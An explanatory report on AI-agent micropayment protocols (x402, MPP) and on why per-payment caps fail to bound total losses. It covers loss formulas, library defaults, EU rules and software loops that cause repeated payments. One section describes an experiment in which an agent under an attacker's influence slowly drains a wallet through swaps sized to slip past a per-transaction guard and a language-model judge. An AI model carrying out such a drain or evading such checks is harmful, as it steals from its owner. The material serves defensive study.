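# AI agent micropayments and losses below per-transaction caps

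## How a program pays for a single web request

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, such as a search, a database query, or a call to another company's service. Many of those services cost money. Since 2025, several companies have built ways for agents to pay for individual requests, often a cent or less each, without an account at the seller or a person at a checkout. A single payment of this size can do little harm, but a faulty or manipulated agent can make thousands before anyone checks, and the losses can add up even if each payment stays under a per-transaction cap.

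x402 is an open protocol for payments of this kind. The name comes from the numbered status codes that web servers return, of which 404 ("not found") is the famous one. Code 402 means "Payment Required", and for decades almost nobody used it. Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, put it to work in May 2025, as Reppel, Roscoe and Nickerson (2025), in *Introducing x402 V2*, recount.

Coinbase has since handed the protocol over to the x402 Foundation, which sits under the Linux Foundation, a home for shared software projects. Coinbase says the x402 Foundation launched in April 2026 with forty member organizations. API Evangelist, a site that tracks web interfaces, dates the technical charter to 31 March 2026 and the start of operations to 14 July, so the sources probably differ over what counts as a launch. The x402 Foundation maintains the specification and the reference code. Services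 called facilitators move the money. Anyone may run one, and Coinbase's is one of several.

### Why a card cannot carry a one-cent charge

A card payment costs the seller a percentage of the sale plus a fixed fee. Stripe's *Pricing built for any business model* lists rates starting at 2.9% plus 30 cents per successful charge. At that rate, the fee on a one-cent sale is just over 30 cents, about thirty times the price. The seller breaks even at about 31 cents, and the fee takes 63% of a 50-cent sale but only 4.4% of a $20 sale. Consistent with this, Stripe's *MPP*, a guide for businesses that charge software agents, lists a minimum of $0.50 for card payments and one cent for stablecoin payments.

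Sellers of cheap web services have long avoided paying the fixed fee on every request by bundling many requests into one payment. The customer opens an account, enters a card, buys credit or accepts a monthly bill, and copies an access key into a configuration file. Coinbase objects that this setup assumes a human, which is awkward for an agent that finds a useful data service halfway through a task. Coinbase is arguing as a vendor, and an agent with a browser could perhaps fill in the form, though the thirty-cent fixed fee would still apply.

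A stablecoin is a digital token meant to hold the value of a currency. The most important one here is USDC, which tracks the US dollar. Paying with it adds an entry to a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in agreement, and the network charges a fee for the entry, called gas. On some networks the fee is tiny. Coinbase's facilitator pays the gas itself and charges the seller $0.001 per settled payment after the first 1,000 each month, which suggests that gas doesn't routinely cost more than that. The seller of a one-cent request therefore keeps nine tenths of a cent. The lowest price at which a sale earns anything has dropped from about 31 cents to about a tenth of a cent.

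### One cent, from request to delivery

In the example from x402's specification, an agent wants a page of market data priced at $0.01. The transaction involves three parties: the client (the agent's software), the seller's server, and the facilitator, which checks the client's payment for the seller and submits it to the blockchain. The facilitator never holds the money. The steps below follow the order in x402's *Facilitator*, and the times are targets that Coinbase publishes for its own service and aims to meet for 95% of calls.

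1. The client sends an ordinary web request with no payment attached.
2. The server returns status 402 with a header named PAYMENT-REQUIRED. Inside, in encoded form, is a list of acceptable ways to pay. Each entry gives a network, a token, a recipient address, a time limit (60 seconds in the example) and an amount. The amount reads 10000, in units of which a million make one USDC, hence one cent. This exchange costs one normal web round trip.
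3. The client picks an entry and signs a payment authorization with the wallet's private key. This is a local calculation. No money moves yet and the client pays no gas.
4. The client repeats the request, now with the authorization in a header named PAYMENT-SIGNATURE. That is a second web round trip, which stays open until delivery.
5. The server forwards the authorization to the facilitator for verification. Target time: 60 milliseconds on Base, the low-fee network that Coinbase started, and 275 on Solana, another widely used network.
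6. The server does the work, for however long the work takes.
7. The server sends the authorization to the facilitator again, this time for settlement. The facilitator submits it to the blockchain, where the cent changes hands, and waits for confirmation. Target time: 900 milliseconds on Base, 1,500 on Solana.
8. The server returns the data with status 200 and a PAYMENT-RESPONSE header that carries the transaction's reference. If settlement failed, the client gets another 402 instead.

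On Base, the two facilitator calls take a total of 0.96 seconds if they meet their target times. No outside measurement confirms those figures, but they are consistent with Coinbase's less precise statement that a payment settles in about a second.

The header names belong to version 2 of the protocol, which Reppel and colleagues announced in December 2025. Version 1 used X-PAYMENT and X-PAYMENT-RESPONSE and put the price in the response body. According to Coinbase, the old names in an error message usually indicate that the client and server are using different versions.

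Because of the order of steps 6 to 8, both the seller and the buyer can lose money. The seller does the work before the money arrives, so it can lose the cost of one request. The buyer pays its cent before its software sees any of the data, and the protocol has no step for getting the money back if the data turn out to be worthless.

### What the signature covers

On Base and similar networks, the authorization follows EIP-3009, a standard that lets a token holder sign a transfer for someone else to submit. The USDC contract, the blockchain program that keeps the token's balances, has a function for accepting these authorizations. The x402 specification lists six signed fields: the payer's address, the recipient's address, the amount, the start time, the expiry time, and a random one-time number called the nonce. In the specification's example, the start and expiry times are 65 seconds apart.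 The signature is valid on only one network. If anyone changes the amount or the recipient, the signature no longer matches and the transfer fails, so neither the seller nor the facilitator can increase the payment. They also cannot use the authorization twice, because the contract rejects a nonce that has already been used. Fireblocks, which safeguards digital assets for institutions, describes the result in *x402 concepts* as a single transfer of a specific amount with no long-lived approval.

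The signed authorization is a tighter commitment than handing over a card number, but its six fields omit the address of the web page and the description of the goods. Both travel in the same message, outside the signed part. An auditor who later reads the blockchain can see that one wallet paid another a cent at a certain second, but cannot tell from the signed record what the cent bought or which task required it. An optional extension, which Coinbase's development kit leaves off by default, would provide much of this missing information by having the server sign both its offer and a receipt.

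The authorization contains no running total of the payer's spending. Before a transfer, the facilitator checks that the signature is genuine, the wallet holds enough money, the amount meets the price, the time window is open, the terms match the seller's, and a simulated transfer succeeds. Only the balance check concerns the payer's means, and it compares the balance with this one payment. A wallet that starts with $500 can therefore pass it for 50,000 one-cent payments in a row. Coinbase's facilitator also screens both addresses against sanctions lists and other risk signals, but this screening is meant to detect illicit money and wouldn't catch an agent that overspends its owner's budget with legitimate funds.

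The nonce stops a signature from being used twice, but nothing in the exchange prevents another signature from being made. x402's specification deliberately leaves spending controls to whoever builds the client, listing "client-side budget management" as out of scope. Some builders put the limits in the service that signs. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* describes this arrangement and states that the company's paying agent enforces no spending limit of its own. Other builders let the developer set caps in the client.

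None of the eight steps involves a person. Coinbase's *How it works* describes the same sequence in nine steps, also with a client, a server and a facilitator as the actors. The human decision came earlier, when somebody put money in the wallet and gave the software the means to sign. A developer can add a pause for approval before step 3, but the protocol works without one, and waiting ten seconds for a person to approve a one-second payment is awkward.

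### When one signature covers more than a fixed charge

The flow above uses the scheme that x402 calls "exact", in which one signature authorizes one transfer at a price known beforehand. This works well for a weather report but poorly for a language model's output, because the cost depends on how many tokens (fragments of text) the model produces, which nobody knows when the request arrives.

The "upto" scheme handles requests whose price depends on usage. The buyer signs a maximum, the server does the work, and the server then settles for the amount used. In Base's developer example, the buyer authorizes up to $0.10, uses $0.04 worth of the service, and is charged $0.04. According to Polygon, another network, the server computes the final amount from actual usage and passes it on at settlement. The buyer is therefore committed to the maximum for a limited time and relies on the seller to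 measure usage. Anyone keeping a budget should count the authorization as $0.10 until the settlement record shows $0.04. Coinbase's facilitator settles "upto" payments on Solana and on networks that run Ethereum-style contracts, while Cloudflare's documentation for the same protocol lists the scheme only for the Ethereum-style networks.

On those networks, "upto" also requires a token allowance. According to Coinbase's *CdpPaymentScheme*, the scheme settles through Permit2, a shared contract that moves tokens on the owner's signed instruction. The wallet must approve Permit2 once for each token before the first such payment, and the approval stays on the blockchain afterward. The approval alone moves no tokens, because each draw through Permit2 still needs the owner's signature. An allowance granted directly to a seller's contract would be looser, because the contract could draw on it repeatedly,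 up to the allowed sum, without another signature. A plain one-cent price on Base needs neither kind of allowance. According to Base's *Charge for an API*, it resolves to USDC and settles through EIP-3009.

The developer-tools company thirdweb built its own, broader version of "upto", in which one authorization covers a series of payments. In *Sign once, settle many times with x402*, Verges gives the example of a user who authorizes $1 once and then spends a cent a hundred times without signing again. In the ordinary version, a $1 authorization ends after one settlement, whatever the amount, while thirdweb's stays open until the dollar is spent. A reviewer who sees only "upto, $1" in a log cannot tell which version the agent agreed to.

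Both versions still put a transaction on the blockchain for every charge. Each transaction takes most of a second and costs a tenth of a cent, which becomes the main expense once prices fall low enough. In May 2026, Whiteside, Roscoe and colleagues announced a remedy in *Introducing x402 Batch Settlement*. The buyer first deposits money in an escrow contract. With each request, the buyer's software signs a voucher, a sort of IOU, for the total owed so far. After ten one-cent requests, the vouchers are for $0.01, $0.02 and so on up to $0.10, and the seller needs to redeem only the last. The server checks each voucher by verifying its signature, without consulting the blockchain during the request.

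Here the payer has locked up the whole deposit and has promised the sum on the latest voucher. According to x402's documentation, the price in the 402 response is still the maximum for each request, as under "upto", and the seller records actual usage up to that amount. Coinbase has withdrawn the scheme from its simplified server software because that software could accept a buyer's payment without paying the receiver. Buyers can still use the scheme.

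Circle, the company that issues USDC, also settles in bulk, but the buyer still signs a separate EIP-3009 authorization for each fixed payment, as in the one-cent example. Circle later nets the payments out and pays gas once per batch, which lowers settlement costs without changing what the buyer has authorized.

Stripe and Tempo, a blockchain built for payments, wrote a rival called the Machine Payments Protocol, or MPP. It also starts from a 402 response but uses different headers. WWW-Authenticate carries the seller's terms, Authorization normally carries the proof of payment, and Payment-Receipt arrives with the goods. *The "Payment" HTTP Authentication Scheme* (Ryan, Moxey and colleagues, 2026) is a draft of the design submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops most internet standards. The draft will lapse in March 2027 unless it is renewed, and its details are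 likely to change. On Tempo's network, MPP offers single charges, subscriptions, and sessions.

A session works much like x402's batched scheme. In an example from MPP's *Sessions*, a buyer deposits $10 worth of a stablecoin in a channel to one seller, a language-model service that charges $0.000025 per token. As each chunk of text arrives, the buyer signs a voucher for the new running total. The deposit buys 400,000 tokens, and the only blockchain transactions are those that open, top up, and close the channel, plus any settlements the seller schedules in between. A voucher may authorize more than the buyer has used. The seller's software is supposed to collect only the recorded spend, but the seller keeps that record, so a cautious buyer assumes the seller could collect the voucher's full amount.

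Sessions also make payment faster. Under "exact", a client that pays for one request at a time must wait about a second for each settlement. An earlier edition of MPP's *Sessions* states that checking a voucher takes microseconds. After the deposit, the speed of spending depends almost entirely on how fast the service can deliver.

The deposit limits the loss in one channel, and the unspent part returns to the buyer when the channel closes. Channels do not expire on their own, but a buyer whose seller has stopped responding can request closure on the blockchain and withdraw after a grace period of 900 seconds. According to MPP's documentation, the client software's maxDeposit setting limits how much it can lock up in each channel separately, so a client that opens a replacement channel can lock up the same amount again.

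## Why a cap on each payment does not cap the total

Since x402 leaves budgets to whoever builds the client, the amount an agent can lose depends on which limits the builder chose. A per-transaction cap limits the size of each payment, and an aggregate limit restricts total spending over a session, a day or some other period. A prefunded balance is money the owner put in the agent's wallet in advance. If nothing tops up the wallet automatically, the balance is the most the agent can lose.

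A per-transaction cap limits each payment but not the total, because the client checks each price against the cap without counting what it has already paid. A client with a cap of $0.10 will refuse a seller that asks for $500, whether by mistake or on purpose. But the same cap allows 10,000 payments of $0.05, which also total $500.

### A bound on the loss

The most an agent can lose before somebody stops it is

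L = min(B, p × r × (D + S))

where

- B is the reachable money, meaning the most the agent could pay out during the incident however fast it went;
- p is the price per payment;
- r is the number of payments per unit of time;
- D is the detection delay, the time between the first unwanted payment and the moment a person or a monitor notices;
- S is the time it then takes to stop the agent.

The loss is the smaller of the two terms. The second term is spending speed multiplied by time. A per-transaction cap limits p but does not affect r, D or S.

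For a wallet without top-ups, B is the balance. If the wallet refills itself from a company account, B is whatever the refills can draw from that account, which may be a large sum. An aggregate limit lowers B to the amount the limit allows during the incident. B also includes deposits in payment channels and in any replacement channels the client can open.

The formula gives an upper limit on the loss and may well overstate it, because it treats every payment as wasted when some may have bought something useful. It also assumes that p and r are constant. If they vary, the limit still holds if it is calculated with their highest values.

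### A weekend at five cents a call

An agent that pays $0.05 per call and makes 100 calls a minute spends $300 an hour, though each payment is only half of a $0.10 per-transaction cap. If it starts repeating a useless call at 17:00 on a Friday, perhaps because a retry rule has no limit, and nobody notices and stops it until 09:00 on Monday, it can make up to 384,000 payments in those 64 hours.

The table shows what the agent pays out under different arrangements. In the rows with an aggregate limit, the wallet holds plenty of money and the agent has used none of its allowance when the fault begins.

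| Arrangement | Paid out by Monday 09:00 | When the money goes |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet refills itself, no aggregate limit | $19,200 | Continuously |
| $500 in the wallet, no refill | $500 | All gone by 18:40 on Friday |
| $50 per calendar day | $200 | Ten minutes on each of four days |
| $50 per rolling 24 hours | $150 | Ten minutes from 17:00 on Friday, Saturday and Sunday |
| $2 per rolling hour | $128 | 24 seconds in every hour |

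The $0.10 cap applies in every row but never blocks a payment, because it checks only the price of each call, and that price is acceptable. Lowering the cap wouldn't help much. A $0.05 cap would still allow every payment, and a $0.04 cap would block the service entirely, including the calls the owner wanted.

Detection delay matters far more. If a monitor raises an alarm after ten minutes and a person takes another five to shut the agent down, the self-refilling wallet loses $75, or 1/256 of the weekend loss. S is rarely zero, because stopping the software does not cancel the payment authorizations it has already signed. In x402's example, these stay valid for about a minute, so up to $5 more could go out.

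The example's rate of 100 calls a minute requires either two or more requests in progress at once or one of the voucher schemes. A client that waits for each payment to settle on Base, at about a second apiece, can make at most around 60 calls a minute. At that rate, spending falls to $180 an hour and the weekend costs at most $11,520.

### Daily limits and the clock

The limit of $50 per calendar day allows $200 of spending in less than three days, because the 64 hours span four dates. The agent spends $50 in the first ten minutes on Friday. Its payments then fail until midnight, when the counter resets, and it spends another $50 in the first ten minutes of Saturday.

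The loss can double if the fault spans the daily reset. If the limit is $50 a day and the fault begins at 23:50, the agent spends $50 by midnight and another $50 by 00:10. The reset may also not fall at local midnight. If the software counts days in Coordinated Universal Time, the allowance resets at 19:00 or 20:00 in New York.

A rolling window avoids the double allowance by limiting the agent to $50 in any 24-hour period. Before each payment, the software adds up everything the agent has paid in the preceding 24 hours and refuses the payment if the new total would exceed $50. The agent that starts at 23:50 still spends $50 by midnight, but those payments continue to count after midnight. It cannot pay again until 23:50 the next evening, when the oldest payment drops out of the sum and frees five cents.

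An exact rolling limit requires a record of the time and amount of every recent payment, while a calendar-day limit requires only a running total. The record is still small, since spending $50 five cents at a time produces 1,000 entries. A rolling limit can also annoy the owner. After a legitimate burst of spending on Monday afternoon, the agent may have to wait until Tuesday afternoon to spend again, whereas a limit that resets at midnight would let it resume by morning.

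The length of the window involves a similar trade-off. Limits of $2 an hour and $50 a day allow nearly the same spending over a full day. If someone catches a fault within 15 minutes, however, losses can reach $2 under the hourly limit and $50 under the daily one. But the hourly limit also blocks any legitimate task that needs $10 of data in ten minutes. An owner can combine a loose limit over a short window with a tighter limit over a longer one. Circle's command-line tool, for example, accepts daily, weekly and monthly caps alongside a per-transaction cap.

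### What the client libraries cap by default

Several common libraries cap each payment at ten cents by default, and many developers never change the default.

Avery SDK, a development kit for x402 clients, has a default cap of 100,000 units, or $0.10 in USDC. The SDK's *Agent Spend Controls* warns developers that this cap limits each payment but not the number of calls or the day's spending.

The protocol's official software also caps each payment but not the total. The original JavaScript package, x402-fetch, has the same default maximum of 0.1 USDC per payment. According to its documentation, reproduced in Pkg Stats' *x402-fetch*, the function checks each price against the maximum before it signs. It has no setting to cap the total. Coinbase uses the same default in its kit for web pages.

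The maintainers have deprecated x402-fetch in favor of a package for version 2 of the protocol, and the new wrapper function has no maximum-payment setting. Socket's *@x402/fetch*, a security company's view of the package's source code, shows that the function takes only the ordinary web-request function and a client object that makes the payments, so any cap has to be in the client object. To prevent loops, the wrapper will not attach a payment to a request that already carries one. It allows one more attempt, with a fresh signature, if the developer's own code reports that it has repaired a failed payment. Both rules apply within a single call of the function and reset when an agent calls it again.

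The official x402 Python package now caps each payment at $1 by default, for dollar-pegged tokens that the software recognizes. In what appears to be an older edition of the documentation, the maximum was an optional policy that the developer had to register, so the new default is an improvement. But it still limits only individual payments, and the documented options don't seem to include a cumulative cap. The software company thirdweb also gave a default of 1 USDC in its October 2025 documentation, but its later source code describes the same setting without mentioning a default, so that figure may be out of date.

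Sellers can read these defaults too, and can set their prices exactly at the cap. At 100 payments a minute, a seller that does this collects $600 an hour from the client with the ten-cent cap and $6,000 an hour from the client with the one-dollar cap.

Avery SDK measures the cap in the smallest unit of whatever token the seller asks for, so the cap's dollar value depends on the token. 100,000 units is $0.10 in USDC, which has six decimal places, but would be $1,000 in a dollar-pegged token with two. The cap limits each payment to the dollar amount the developer intended only if the developer also controls which tokens the agent may use.

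Coinbase's TypeScript kit has a built-in limit on total spending, but it does nothing until the developer sets it. In the example in Coinbase's *SpendControls*, the agent may spend at most one cent per payment and five cents over 24 hours, which Coinbase describes as a rolling total, so a sixth one-cent payment within that period would fail. Every setting is optional, however, and a developer who sets only the per-payment cap gets no limit on the total. The total also covers only one token, because amounts in tokens with different units cannot be added together. A separate setting restricts the agent to approved tokens, and without it a payment in another token would apparently not count toward the total. According to Coinbase's *Configure Your x402 Client*, these controls are not available in Python.

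An independent Python client, tx402, offers an hourly cap, but by default each running process keeps its own count. Base's example client checks both a per-request cap and a session cap before signing, and Base advises developers who handle real money to use a total that covers all their processes. As far as I know, these measures protect only developers who choose to use them.

The only aggregate limit that applies without any action by the developer is from Circle's wallet service, which limits agent wallets to 100 USDC a month unless the owner changes the limit. The runaway agent from the weekend example would reach it after twenty minutes. If the month is a calendar month, a fault that runs past midnight on the last day could cost $200 in forty minutes, still about a hundredth of the $19,200. The limit covers only wallets on live networks, so a developer won't see it working on a test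 network.

### A slow drain in a simulated market

In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) ran an experiment on the gap between a per-transaction limit and total losses. The experiment used a guard that sits between an agent and its signing key, simulates each proposed transaction, and blocks signing if the result would break the owner's policy. The policy included a loss limit of 3% of the value sent out plus $25 for each transaction, and a limit of $5,000 on the combined losses from all transactions in a session.

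The test environment was a set of contracts on a local blockchain, with a wallet worth about $1.85 million. One of the attacks Ghosh scripted was a slow drain designed to stay within the per-transaction rule. An agent under the attacker's influence makes 20 to 30 token swaps at a trading pool that pays 98.5% of a fair quote, and the attacker keeps the difference. Each swap loses about 1.8%, which is within the guard's 3% allowance, so no single swap breaks the rule.

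Without the guard, the attacker gained between $5,700 and $10,800, depending on the variant. With the guard, the attacker still gained between $4,530 and $4,760 in nine of the ten variants before the session budget ran out. In the tenth, the first swap broke the per-transaction rule. These nine were the only ones of the suite's 140 harmful scenarios that the guard failed to prevent.

The budget saved about a fifth of the money in the smallest drain and more than half in the largest. These percentages mostly reflect when Ghosh ended the attack. With 300 swaps instead of 30, the loss without the budget would keep growing until the wallet or the pool ran out of funds, while the loss with it would stay below $5,000.

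Ghosh also had a language model judge each proposed swap individually, and it stopped none of the five slow drains it reviewed. A list of approved contracts stopped all of them, but only because the attacker's pool was not on the list. Ghosh notes that the list would not have stopped a drain through an approved pool.

The session budget also refused nine of 200 legitimate transactions. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 legitimate transactions each, and in three of them the budget ran out after 23 to 31 transactions because ordinary trading fees and price movements counted as losses. A budget that resets with each session has the same weakness as a daily limit that resets at midnight. An attacker who can continue into a second session can try to take another $5,000.

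These were swaps with losses of a few hundred dollars each, not micropayments, and Ghosh designed the simplified market together with the guard. The dollar figures are therefore a poor guide to what an x402 client would lose. The mechanism should carry over, and the per-transaction rule would be even weaker at five cents a payment, since a five-cent loss is far below the $25 allowance. The guard as built would also miss x402 payments because it checks transactions that the wallet sends. An x402 payment authorization is instead a message signed off the blockchain, which Ghosh lists as outside the guard's coverage.

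### How EU rules limit small card payments

European payment law has for years combined a cap on each payment with a limit on the total. Banks must normally ask for strong customer authentication, meaning two independent proofs of identity, such as a card and a PIN. Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 lets them skip this step for small payments, but only while the running total or the number of payments also stays low.

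| Exempt payment | Cap on one payment | Cumulative sum since last authentication | Or: consecutive payments since last authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contactless, in a shop (Article 11) | €50 | €150 | 5 |
| Remote, such as online (Article 16) | €30 | €100 | 5 |

The payment must meet the cap and also either the limit on the total sum or the limit on the number of payments. A 2022 amendment, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/2360, dealt with access to account information and did not change these figures. The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal in November 2025 on the Payment Services Regulation, which calls for new technical standards, so the figures may change in the coming years.

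Without the second condition, a thief with a stolen contactless card could pay €50 in one shop after another until the owner noticed. Because of that condition, the terminal soon requires a PIN, which the thief probably doesn't have.

For machine payments, it matters a lot whether a limit applies to the total spent or to the number of payments. At five cents per payment, a limit of five payments would stop an agent after 25 cents, too soon for most purposes. A limit of €100 would stop it after 2,000 payments, or twenty minutes at the speed in the weekend example. Avery SDK's guide still recommends counting paid calls as well as money, and its sample code allows three calls. Such a limit makes sense for a single user request, where more than a handful of purchases would be suspicious, but is far too low for a whole day.

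Unlike the daily limits above, the European counters reset only when the customer authenticates, not at midnight or after 24 hours, so a person has to act before the next run of unchecked payments can begin. In the weekend example, a $50 limit of this type would hold the loss to $50, because nobody is there to renew it before Monday. It would also leave an agent that was working correctly idle from ten past five on Friday.

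## How software faults turn into repeated payments

In the weekend example, a retry rule without a limit kept an agent paying for a useless call. Several other ordinary faults can start a payment loop, a sequence of paid requests that the software repeats without new instructions from a person. None of them requires an attack, and each payment in the loop can be small, valid and well under the cap.

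### When the seller fails after taking the money

An agent requests a company report that costs five cents, receives status 402 with the price, signs an authorization and repeats the request. The seller collects the five cents, but then its database times out, and the agent gets status 500, the general code for a server error. The agent's software follows the standard rule for server errors and tries again. The new request carries no payment, so the server quotes its price again and the agent pays another five cents. The agent pays five cents for every failed attempt while the database stays down.

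The rule makes sense for free requests, because many server errors clear up within seconds. PolicyLayer's *Securing the X402 Protocol*, a blog post by a company that sells spending controls for agents' wallets, describes much the same sequence for paid requests. In its example, the agent sends the money first and then shows the seller proof of payment. In x402's documentation, the server does the work before settling the payment, so a server that follows it can skip the charge if the work fails. The loop of repeated payments is therefore more likely with a seller that settles first, perhaps to avoid doing unpaid work.

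Even when the steps follow x402's order, an agent can pay and get nothing useful. The connection may drop after settlement but before the reply arrives. Or the server may return an empty result with status 200, the code for success, and settle the payment as usual. The language model still lacks the report, so it requests it again. The official JavaScript client's guard against repeat payments doesn't prevent the second payment, because it resets with each new call.

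A seller can also lose track of a payment that went through. Suppose the agent pays five cents, but the blockchain takes longer than usual to confirm the transfer. The server times out, treats the payment as failed, and returns another 402. The agent cannot tell from the second 402 alone whether its first payment went through. It signs a new authorization, and both transfers settle. The same thing can happen when a seller runs several copies of its server and the retry reaches a copy that has no record of the first payment.

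### How a payment identifier stops the second charge

Programmers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. A purchase becomes idempotent when the client gives it an identifier and the server keeps a record of that identifier:

1. Before paying, the client creates a random identifier for the purchase and saves it.
2. The client sends the identifier along with the paid request.
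3. The server stores the identifier, the payer's address and the details of the request. It then does the work and settles the payment, in whichever order it normally uses.
4. If an error comes back, or nothing does, the client retries with the same identifier.
5. The server looks up the identifier. If the first payment went through, it finishes the work or returns the stored result without charging again.

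A payment identifier prevents repeat charges after a server error or a forgotten payment, but only if the client and server both handle it correctly. The client has to use the same identifier for every attempt. If the retry code creates a new one each time, the server will treat each attempt as a new purchase. The client also has to save the identifier before it pays, or it will lose the identifier if it crashes.

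All copies of the server need access to the same record, which has to outlast the retries. A seller that deletes its records after an hour will charge again if the agent retries after two. The server should also check that the repeated request matches the original. Otherwise a buyer could pay for a five-cent report and use its identifier to fetch a five-dollar one.

The nonce in an x402 authorization prevents some repeated payments, because it stops a resent authorization from moving money twice. But a server without a record of the nonce would treat the contract's rejection as a failed payment and return another 402. The client would then sign an authorization with a new nonce, which the contract would accept as a second payment. A server could use the nonce as the purchase identifier if it keeps a record of it and the client resends the old authorization before signing a new one.

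A buyer can get some protection without the seller's help. PolicyLayer suggests that the client record the web address of each recent payment and block a second payment to the same address within a set time. This would end the five-cent loop after one payment, although the agent still wouldn't have its report. It would also block an agent that needs to buy from the same address every minute, such as one that follows a share price.

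### Loops in which every purchase succeeds

An identifier does not prevent repeated payments when each request is a new purchase. An agent that has ordered a long computation might pay five cents to ask whether the result is ready, be told "not yet", and ask again ten seconds later. The seller answers each time, as it was paid to do. If the computation has crashed, the answer never changes, and over a twelve-hour night the agent makes 4,320 checks and pays $216.

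A stopping rule can limit the number of checks or set a deadline. The client can also double the wait after each check. Starting from ten seconds, that would reduce the night's 4,320 checks to 13 and the total cost to 65 cents, but a finished result could go unnoticed for more than five hours. Downloading numbered pages can also lead to repeated payments. In an example from PolicyLayer, a seller charges ten cents a page, so an agent that keeps requesting the next page spends $1,000 on 10,000 pages.

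An owner can also pay repeatedly for the same thing when one agent hands a task to many others. Suppose a coordinating agent splits a research task among 20 sub-agents that all need the same five-cent data set. None has a record of what the others have bought, so the owner pays for it 20 times. If one sub-agent then crashes, and the coordinator treats the whole task as failed and starts over, the sub-agents make 20 more payments, which brings the total to $2 for data that should have cost five cents.

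Limiting each agent's steps may not help much here. *AI API Cost Control*, a post by 1bcMax for a company that sells access to language models through x402, describes three agents that call one another in a chain, each with a limit of 50 steps, and counts 150 steps in all. But the maximum is far higher if every call starts a fresh count. The first agent can call the second 50 times, and the second can call the third 50 times during each of those calls, so the third can take 50 × 50 × 50 = 125,000 steps. If each of those steps buys something for five cents, the task costs $6,250 without any agent exceeding its limit.

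Two agents can also keep buying from each other. Agent A pays agent B five cents to check a summary. B needs more detail, so it pays A five cents for a clarification. The clarification changes the summary, which then needs another check. How much anyone loses depends on the prices and on who owns the wallets. If both agents charge five cents, the payments cancel out, and the loop costs only the facilitator's fees and the expense of running the language models. If B charges ten cents and A charges five, A's owner loses five cents a round to B's owner. If A answers B's questions for free, A's owner loses the full price of every check.

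Anhaia, in *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, suggests computing a short fingerprint of each request an agent sends and stopping the conversation when the same fingerprint appears twice. This takes little computation and catches exact repeats, but language models often reword a question, and changing one word changes the fingerprint. A legitimate retry would also stop the conversation, so Anhaia recommends a higher threshold for requests that an agent repeats on purpose.

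### Sixty-three overruns in public bug reports

The fullest record of such faults is *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026), an independent researcher's catalogue. It lists 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents from 21 open-source projects overran their budgets. The incidents involved charges that users owed to language model and other API providers, not x402 payments.

Khan collected the cases from GitHub, where developers publish code and users report faults. Each project had at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark, and either offered a budget setting or had a fault report whose title mentioned runaway costs. Khan then searched the fault reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". For the first batch, a language model narrowed about 950 search results before a person categorized those that remained. For the second batch, a person searched directly.

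The catalogue has 110 rows, of which 63 are the confirmed incidents. In another 28, a project's maintainers acknowledged that a budget control was missing or broken. Fourteen are requests for such a control, and five are borderline. Khan also sorted all the rows by mechanism.

| Mechanism | Rows | Frameworks affected |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that users cannot see properly | 22 | 9 |
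| Growth of the text sent to the model | 13 | 7 |
| Growth of stored data | 13 | 5 |
| Missing or broken budget control | 12 | 6 |
| One task handed to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings for the model provider silently lost | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media that inflate requests | 6 | 2 |

Retry loops are the largest group, but the 27 rows include requests and acknowledged gaps, so not all of them are confirmed losses. The boundaries between the groups are also loose. A second person sorted the rows without seeing the first person's choices, and the two agreed only moderately on the mechanism, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). They agreed reliably only on the groups for hidden costs and for images and other media.

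Agreement was much higher, at 0.837, on whether a row was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request. But the figure of 63 comes from a different grouping, so the higher score does not directly support it. Khan warns that the line between a confirmed incident and a feature request is partly a matter of convention.

The largest confirmed loss is about $2,150, for a single user. Another user spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because the step that condenses long conversations got stuck in a loop. Many rows have no dollar figure.

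Khan also warns that the catalogue cannot show how common overruns are, because the selection favored projects with known cost problems. Khan then took 20 popular agent projects without filtering for such problems and found candidate reports in 12 of them. One person coded that sample, mostly from titles and first comments. The result suggests that the faults are not confined to a few badly built projects, but it does not measure what share of agents overspend.

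Khan found no case in which someone prevented an overrun before any user had paid. That result is almost inevitable when cases come from bug reports, because nobody has a reason to report an overrun that was prevented.

Retry loops, missing budgets and duplicated work among sub-agents would cause losses under x402 in almost the same way, because those losses depend on how often the software sends a request. Growing text raises a bill based on the amount of text, as under x402's "upto" scheme, but does not change a fixed five-cent price.

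For the same reason, limits on the number of steps should work better for fixed-price payments than they did for model bills. Khan replayed one of the retry loops under the step limits of three agent frameworks, with a budget of $0.0054. On one provider's model, the overshoot reached 1,395% of the budget, because the cost of a step varies widely with how much text the model produces. If each paid call costs a fixed five cents, a limit of 50 calls caps spending at $2.50, as long as one counter covers all the agents.

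### The $47,000 conversation

In a story that circulates in blog posts and vendors' marketing, two agents in a team of four kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days, and the system ran up $47,000 in API charges. That is almost 22 times the largest loss in Khan's catalogue.

RapidFlow Automation's newsletter *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names the original source as *We Spent $47,000 Running AI Agents in Production*, an article by the engineer Teja Kusireddy in the online publication Towards AI. According to Anhaia, the story appeared on the blogging site Medium before the news site Tech Startups picked it up in November 2025. Alex Goryachev, in the source list of an essay on handoffs between agents, describes the Tech Startups article as a report of Kusireddy's account, so that article doesn't independently confirm the loss.

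The most detailed summary, ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), attributes the system to a company called GetOnStack. ZenML warns that the original article also promotes GetOnStack's platform for running agents, which includes spending and loop limits. Data Party THU's *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, a shorter first-person version, repeats the main figures.

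The weekly bills of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400 total $25,658, which is $21,342 short of the reported $47,000. Data Party THU's wording allows for more spending after the fourth week, and at that week's rate, spending the remaining $21,342 would have taken about eight more days. But ZenML says the entire $47,000 was spent within four weeks. If so, an 11-day loop that ended with the fourth week began during the third, so it cannot explain the sevenfold increase in the second.

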